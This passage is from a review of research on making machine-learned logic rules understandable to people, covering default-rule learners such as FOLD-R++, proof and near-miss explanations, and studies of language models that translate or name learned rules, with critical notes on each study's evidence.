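| Merging first, explanations | 0.75 | Quick sort | 7 → 13 of 20 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Merging first, no explanations | 0.83 | Merge sort | 2 → 9 of 20 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Sorting first, explanations | 0.71 | Dictionary sort | 4 → 10 of 20 | 0.89 / 0.68 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | 0.70 | Insertion sort | 7 → 18 of 19 | 0.88 / 0.64 |

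Quick sort picks one fruit and divides the others into lighter and heavier ones. Insertion sort finds a place for each new fruit by comparing it with its neighbours one after another, and dictionary sort finds the place by repeatedly halving the row.

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). This supports the account based on a smaller search space, but the timing of the lessons could also explain it. The sorting test always came last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging since their sorting lesson. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a lesson's position can affect how well people remember it, but they argue that the changes in strategy show more than better recall.

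The evidence about strategies is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers counted a person as using a strategy if it appeared at least once, and the test had eight rows while practice had only four, so most of these numbers would tend to rise anyway. In the group that had merging first and explanations, quick sort rose only from 17.5% to 24% of all answers. Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations helped this group adopt an efficient strategy and perform better with it. But explanations did not significantly improve sorting overall, and a two-sided test on the published figures gives a p-value above 0.05 for quick sort's higher score, not the 0.043 they report.

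### General rules with exceptions

Another way to shorten a program is to state what usually holds and list the exceptions separately. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017) introduced FOLD, a learner that does this, and Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, present a faster version. In their example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat do not. The learner starts from the claim that everything flies and adds the condition that best separates the examples:

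```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
```

This excludes Kitty but not Polly, and no further condition helps. The learner therefore swaps the positive and negative examples and looks for a rule that covers Polly but not the birds that fly. It gives the exception a new predicate, `ab0`, short for "abnormal":

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)   :- penguin(X).
```

It can swap the examples again to learn exceptions to exceptions. From US census data, FOLD-R++ learned 13 rules for predicting whether someone earns at most $50,000 a year. One of them, with its exceptions and in simplified notation, is:

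```
low_income(X) :- not married(X), not ab4(X), not ab5(X).
ab4(X) :- gain(X) > 6849, not ab1(X), not ab2(X), not ab3(X).
ab1(X) :- age(X) =< 20.
ab2(X) :- education(X) =< 10, gain(X) =< 7978.
ab3(X) :- 27828 < gain(X) =< 34095.
ab5(X) :- age(X) =< 27, education(X) > 12,
          1974 < loss(X) =< 2258.
```

In English, the rule is that unmarried people have low incomes unless they have capital gains above $6,849 or are young and well educated with capital losses in a certain range. The exception for capital gains doesn't apply to people aged 20 or under, to less educated people with gains of at most $7,978, or to anyone with gains between $27,828 and $34,095.

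*FOLD-RM* (2022) notes that writing out such exceptions in full would take many more rules. These six clauses would become 15, because there are four ways to avoid `ab4` and four to avoid `ab5`, and one of the 16 combinations would require a person to be both under 21 and over 27. But readers of the short version must work through nested negations, and names like `ab4` don't help. In the earlier studies of decision lists and of rules about aliens, people struggled when the meaning of one rule depended on others, and took longer when they had to look up definitions. Wang and Gupta argue that default rules resemble human reasoning and that fewer rules are easier to understand, but they did not test either claim on readers.

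A careful reader can still find faults in the census program. One rule applies only to certain farmers and fishers aged 63. Another oddly predicts a low income using `fnlwgt`, a statistical weight for how many people a census record represents. Wang and Gupta point out that a person can correct such a rule directly, without retraining the system.

The table shows their results for the three largest datasets. XGBoost combines many decision trees and does not produce a readable program.

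| Data | RIPPER: rules, accuracy | FOLD-R++: rules, accuracy | XGBoost: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (32,561 records) | 46.9, 70% | 16.7, 84% | 86% |
| Credit cards (30,000) | 38.4, 77% | 19.1, 82% | Ran out of memory |
| Rain in Australia (145,460) | 175.4, 65% | 40.5, 78% | 83% |

The rules for rain were five percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. But longer rule sets aren't always more accurate. FOLD-R, an earlier version of the learner, produced about 596 rules for the income data and was right only 77% of the time. FOLD-R++ produces fewer rules largely because a setting lets it stop refining a rule before it has dealt with every negative example. Without that setting, it produces hundreds of rules. Learning exceptions doesn't guarantee a shorter program, since RIPPER produced fewer rules than FOLD-R++ on 8 of the 12 smaller datasets.

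Wang and Gupta concede that even FOLD-R++'s rules for rain are arguably too many for a person to understand. They designed FOLD-SE to produce a small rule set however large the dataset is. It prunes rules that cover few examples, which also keeps the rules more consistent across samples of the data but may leave rare cases to rules that don't suit them. Wang and Gupta infer that people will understand the result more easily because it is smaller. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) also treats condensed rule sets as more explainable.

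### Explaining one case at a time

Someone who wants the reason for one prediction doesn't need to read all 13 rules. A system called s(CASP) can run the census program and print a proof in stilted English. For person 30, an unmarried 18-year-old, it reports no evidence of marriage or of either exception, a capital gain of zero and an education level of 7. The proof leaves out `ab1`, `ab2` and `ab3`, which don't matter here, but it also leaves out the threshold of $6,849, so person 30 can't tell from it how large a capital gain would have made a difference. Wang and Gupta consider such proofs easy to understand, but did not test whether people could use one to predict the next case.

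A near miss is a case that closely resembles a positive example but falls just outside the concept, so it can show where a rule stops applying. The idea goes back to Patrick Winston's work on machine learning in 1970. For example, Jake is Ted's grandparent because two parent links connect them. Jake and Alice, with one link, are a near miss, and so are Jake and Bob, with three. Either pair would show a student that the relation is not "ancestor". In 2022 Johannes Rabold, Michael Siebers and Ute Schmid published a method that finds near misses for learned rules and ranks them by how closely they resemble the case in question. Their experiment compared people's preferences for rules, examples and near misses, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation people understand best.

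Researchers can also simplify the explanation itself. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, returned to the subject of their earlier study of "dangerous" flowers, mushrooms and cacti, this time with neutral labels such as "has a scent". One of their programs is:

```
needs_water :- habitat_water.
needs_water :- habitat_mud.
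scent :- spiky, needs_water, large_head.
```

In their example, every flower is spiky, and water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so the program can become:

```
needs_water :- habitat_water_or_mud.
scent :- needs_water, large_head.
```

The two programs agree on these flowers, but the shorter one would wrongly predict a scent for a smooth-leaved flower that met the other conditions. The experiment could not reveal this kind of error, because the researchers used all the cases, including the test cases, to work out which details were irrelevant.

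Participants again learned from explained examples and then judged new cases without explanations. People whose explanations merged alternatives were more accurate than people who saw full explanations (p = 0.009). People whose explanations also left out irrelevant details were more accurate (p = 0.016) and faster (p = 0.018) than people who saw full explanations. Leaving out details without merging alternatives did not significantly affect accuracy. Saribatur and colleagues credit the gain in speed to the removal of details, but the group with only that change was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations.

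These results are fairly weak evidence. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups, of 15 to 44 people each, add up to 97. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). A common correction for the six possible comparisons between groups would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, which neither accuracy result meets. The experiment did measure how well people could apply what they had learned from memory, but the researchers wrote the programs themselves, so the results may not carry over to machine-learned programs.

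### Tools for tracing an answer

Long proofs are hard to follow as text. Méndez, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming*, present nev, a tool that draws proofs as diagrams for programs written in Datalog. Their example finds routes through a network in which each link has a cost. The essential part of the proof that point 1 connects to point 9 at a cost of 10 is:

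```
reachable(1,9,10)
    reachable(1,2,7)
        link(1,2,7)      (fact)
    link(2,9,3)          (fact)
```

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that a route through points 4 and 6 costs only 6. To look for such routes, a user can edit the diagram into the shape of a proof with three links, and the tool then fills it with facts from every proof of that shape. The user can then see how the rules work together across many cases without reading each proof.

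The researchers interviewed 14 students while they repaired and improved a faulty version of the program, in sessions that averaged 77 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated how easy each of seven tasks was with the tools and how easy they imagined it would have been without them. The average rating with the tools was at least 2.5 points higher for every task. All the students completed all the tasks, including some on a network with 2,284 links, though one student said the tool "doesn't scale very well".

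These ratings required participants to compare using the tools with a guess at working without them, since nobody did the tasks that way. The interviewers also gave hints on request. Méndez and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that future studies should measure comprehension without an interviewer's guidance. The most experienced student worked out what the program was for during the first task, before using nev. Those with less experience understood it only later, after hints from the interviewers.

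## Language models that put learned rules into words, 2024–2026

Most doctors, chemists and lawyers don't read Prolog, so someone has to put a learned rule into words before they can use it. In the Island Game and fruit-weighing trials, researchers wrote templates, which are sentences with gaps that the learned program fills in. The template for a two-move win described the move as producing two pairs, with gaps for the names of the resources. Sentences like this stay close to the rule, but an expert has to write new templates for every task. A language model can describe any clause in seconds, but the description may read well and still mean something slightly different from the clause.

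### One clause in two translations

Take again the Italian rule for theft by snatching, which contains an exception. It is hand-written, but a learned clause could have the same form:

```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

A faithful translation is "R commits snatch theft against V if R steals an object from V and uses force on that object, and the program cannot prove that R was violent towards V." A more fluent one is "Anyone who steals something by snatching it from another person is guilty of snatch theft." The fluent version is easier to read but omits the last condition, so it also covers a thief who knocks the victim down, which is robbery. People leave out conditions too. For example, Dovier and colleagues introduce the clause with a sentence much like the fluent one and explain the exception afterwards.

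One way to check a translation is to apply it and the program to the same cases and compare the results. Each of the three conditions can hold or fail, which makes eight kinds of case, and the fluent sentence gives a different result from the clause in only one of them. A few random cases could easily miss the error. It is safer to start with a case that satisfies the clause and change one condition at a time. This takes four cases, and one of them is always the violent thief. Whoever judges the cases from the English should not have seen the clause, because they may fill in the missing condition from memory.

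This check would still miss some errors. In the clause, C must be the same object in both conditions. The sentence "R steals something from V and uses force on an object" loses that link, so it would also cover a pickpocket who broke a lock on the way in. Finding this error requires a case with two objects. Someone could also translate the English back into Prolog, then have the computer run both versions on every small case it can generate.

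### How often the translations go wrong

*Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) measured how faithfully language models translate simple rules into words. The rules came from AMIE, a program that finds patterns in large databases of facts. They had at most two conditions, but their predicates had names like `/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team`. Three annotators who knew formal logic rated the translations of 100 rules from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether the translation included every part of the rule in the right logical order) and clarity (whether it was easy to understand).

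| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| The same, told what type of thing each variable stands for | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| The same, also told to reason step by step | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, full prompt | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full prompt | 4.67 | 4.70 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo left out an average of 0.10 predicates per rule and made up 0.09. Telling it the variables' types reduced omissions to 0.07 but increased made-up predicates to 0.13. These numbers are small, but the rules were tiny. A model has many more chances to leave out a condition when it translates a program like the census rules, with exceptions inside exceptions.

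A translation can also make a rule too narrow. In one test, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li used a model to infer the variables' types from three examples of each rule. For one rule about sports tournaments, all three examples involved tennis, so the model labeled a variable as a tennis player, although the rule covered any professional athlete.

Even a translation with a perfect score may mislead, because the annotators' definition of correctness did not cover reliability. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which sounds as if it always holds. But the study accepted rules that were right in as few as 10% of the cases they applied to, and the sentence leaves out how reliable this one is.

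Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also had Gemini score translations for correctness. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators', so it could help pick out the worst translations. But neither the annotators nor Gemini had to apply a rule to a new case, so the study doesn't show whether anyone learned from the translations.

### Teaching people to find a faulty gate

Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people the general strategy of choosing the test that reveals the most information.

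Participants saw electrical circuits in which batteries send current through gates to a light bulb. Exactly one gate is faulty, so the bulb is off. A gate works only if all its incoming cables carry current. To test the circuit, one adds power at some point on a cable. If the bulb comes on, the fault is in a gate whose current reaches the bulb only through that point; otherwise, it is somewhere else.

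The best test divides the suspects as evenly as possible. With eight gates in a row, a test after the fourth leaves four suspects whatever the result, while a test after the first leaves either one or seven. By the entropy formula that ID3 uses, the even split provides 1 bit of information and the uneven split provides 0.54. In a branched circuit, the two groups are harder to work out because current may bypass the test point.

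Hopper, an ILP system, learned this strategy as five programs. It learned each one from a single circuit, and later programs build on earlier ones. The programs check whether all of a gate's current flows through a given point, split the gates into two groups, count the gates in each group, find the most even split, and choose the matching test.

Two language models trained on computer code then described each program in plain English. A third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation of how to do a task. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the explanations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail. Ai and colleagues read the top-scoring quarter for each task and chose one they considered technically correct.

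The model judges preferred these explanations to ones that a model wrote without the coding models' descriptions. For the Island Game and merge sort, they also preferred generated explanations to the templates from the earlier trials. For the circuits, the judges used short texts by human experts as reference answers, but the paper reports no scores for those texts, so it doesn't directly show that the judges preferred the generated lessons to the expert-written ones in the trial.

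The expert's lesson took 38 words to explain how to choose a test: compare the sizes of the two groups for each test, and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated explanation took about 320 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". In the study of rules about aliens, every extra concept slowed readers down.

### What the 144 participants learned

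The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Among the remaining 144 people, 40 taught themselves from examples, 62 also read the generated explanations, and 42 read expert-written explanations instead of the generated ones. Everyone received feedback during the lessons, and both groups with explanations saw extra highlights in their feedback. The final exam had five questions each on circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy is the same in all three subjects, and participants earned more points for choosing a more informative test.

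Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect in any subject (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). The researchers had registered this analysis in advance, so it is the trial's most reliable result. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one.

Ai and colleagues then looked for effects in subgroups, separating the 56 people who did best on their first trial from the other 88. Among those 56, people who read the expert's text scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who taught themselves (p = 0.046) and 0.97 higher than those who read the generated text (p = 0.038). Even in this group, the generated text was not significantly better than self-teaching (p = 0.75).

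These differences are large but very uncertain. If the stronger starters were spread evenly across the conditions, only about 16 read the expert's text and 16 taught themselves, so the true benefit of the text could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. The researchers also divided people in several other ways. For lists, the expert's text helped strong starters who spent longer reading. For pipes, it seemed to help strong starters who read quickly, and only on the harder questions. A correction for multiple comparisons can't account for every other division they might have tried.

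The division may have a more basic problem. The paper describes no scored test before the lessons, so the "first trial" seems to be the first question of the final test. If so, people had already read the explanations, which could have affected who counted as a strong starter, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison within that group. The result doesn't establish that short explanations work, but it is a good reason to run a new trial, with a test before the lessons and the subgroup chosen in advance.

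Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations were too complex for the task, as in the Island Game. Errors in the explanations may also have contributed. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and someone adds power between gates 1 and 3. If the bulb comes on, gate 1 is faulty and the other two must work. But according to the generated explanation for this part of the task, only gates powered exclusively from the test point are certain to work. Gate 3 also gets power from gate 2, so a reader who followed the explanation would still suspect gate 3. The expert's text classifies the gates correctly.

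The researchers had chosen that explanation because other highly rated ones ignored the circuit's structure. In one explanation that participants never saw, the method was to count the gates before and after each test point, which is wrong when a circuit has branches. Despite this error, the three judges gave it 8, 6 and 9 out of 10, so their ratings can't be relied on to predict what people will learn.

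The models in this trial date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models may well avoid the mistake about gate 3, but they would not necessarily teach better, because some of the explanations' length came from the instructions. The prompt asked for a concise explanation but also for a new name for every relevant predicate, and the judges' instructions rewarded depth and detail.

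### Naming what the machine invents

Language models can also do the smaller task of replacing a label such as `inv` with a meaningful name, without changing the rest of the program. Gentili and colleagues tested seven models on this task, using several small programs. Each model suggested three names for each predicate and selected the best, and four models then acted as judges. For family relations, two versions of ChatGPT and the model Command R+ named every predicate correctly. The smaller models did much worse, and some rewrote the rules instead of naming the predicates.

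Fourteen people also judged the names, and they caught mistakes that the models missed. One predicate in a program about arithmetic meant "is a divisor of", but the model judges preferred "divisible", which reverses the relation. If the predicate holds for 3 and 12, that name suggests that 3 is divisible by 12. The people chose the right name. But for one family predicate, four of the fourteen gave full marks to the incorrect name "ancestor", and another four gave it half marks.

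The method failed on real chemistry, when Gentili and colleagues hid the names of 24 predicates in the definitions of molecular structures from the mutagenicity study. They found it hard to tell whether the models' suggestions were meaningful and concluded that a chemist would have to decide. Hiding nearly all the names made the task unrealistically hard, since a real program would usually contain some familiar vocabulary. But experts most need help with unfamiliar concepts, about which a model has the least information. Gentili and colleagues did not test whether the new names helped anyone apply a program, and the family experiment provided only modest evidence that meaningful names help.

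Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, had language models invent the predicates as well as name them. The models looked at positive and negative examples and proposed definitions such as this one, for trains made up of coloured cars:

```
exist_red_car(Train) :- exist_car(Train,Car), color(Car,red).
```

Prolog then ran the definition on some of the examples. If the definition was true of as many negative examples as positive ones, the predicate was unhelpful, and the model could use that result to try again, up to three times. Aleph used the resulting predicates to learn complete rules.

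The researchers tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models would not recognise them. Without help, Aleph learned none of the nine when the cards had no fixed positions. With predicates from seven language models, it learned the correct rule in 58% of attempts. This rose to 73% when the models criticised their own proposals, and to 80% when they received feedback from running the definitions in Prolog.

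However, Prolog's feedback shows what a predicate does, not whether its name is accurate. If a model had called the predicate above `all_cars_red`, Prolog would have returned the same results. Yu and colleagues describe their learned rules as interpretable but report no test with readers. Researchers could check names the same way as translations, by asking people to judge cases from the name alone and comparing their answers with Prolog's.

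### When the expert can answer back

In all these systems, the explanation goes from the machine to the person. An expert who spots a mistake may want to correct the machine, and the machine may have a good reason to disagree. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, define a set of rules for such an exchange. Each side sends a prediction, an explanation and a tag that shows how it responds to the other's last message:

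| Response to the other side's message | Tag |
|---|---|
| Agrees with both the prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
| Agrees with only one of them and changes its own view | Revise |
| Agrees with only one of them and keeps its own view | Refute |
| Agrees with neither | Reject |

An exchange counts as intelligible to the expert if the expert ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. The same test applies to the machine, and an exchange that is intelligible to both is two-way intelligible. If the explanations are logical clauses, a computer can check whether they agree by testing for a form of logical equivalence. If they are in English, a person or another model has to judge whether they agree.

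Baskar and colleagues applied the tags to an earlier study in which a senior radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. The program used a decision tree to predict whether each patient had Covid. The radiologist's comments amounted to ratifying 17 explanations, refuting 11 and rejecting 2. The program's prediction was right in 21 cases, but in four of those its explanation was incomplete or incorrect. The program could not respond to the radiologist's criticism.

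Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested real exchanges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose explanations were ordinary text instead of learned rules. Two chemists each discussed with the model how to make 20 small molecules. By the definition, 19 of one chemist's exchanges and 17 of the other's were two-way intelligible. The chemist with less chemical expertise had the higher number, which the researchers attribute to chance, because the model could propose very different plans for the same molecule. They also ran exchanges about X-rays, using a database of existing reports in place of radiologists because none were available.

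Such figures are better evidence of agreement than of understanding. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) says the exchange aims to find out whether the two sides truly understand each other's reasoning. But a chemist can ratify a plan without being able to make a similar one, or refute a plan they understand perfectly. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that a refutation alone doesn't show whether the expert understood. Their formal argument assumes that an expert performs better after revising, which would be false if the machine had led the expert into a mistake.

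Mestha and colleagues also found that the model could accept a chemist's explanation without improving. In the exchanges with the chemists, nothing checked whether the model's revisions made its answers better. In the experiments with stored answers, they let the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases increased.

Mestha and colleagues also adapted Michie's ultra-strong criterion. An exchange met their version for the chemist if every reply was a ratification or revision and at least one was a revision. None of the 40 exchanges did. The chemists may still have changed their minds in some of them, since a single refutation ruled an exchange out. The researchers did not measure whether the chemists' own work improved, because they found it difficult to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise. A study could avoid this problem by having each chemist plan routes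 to new molecules alone, before and after the exchanges, and asking other chemists to grade the plans without knowing which came first.
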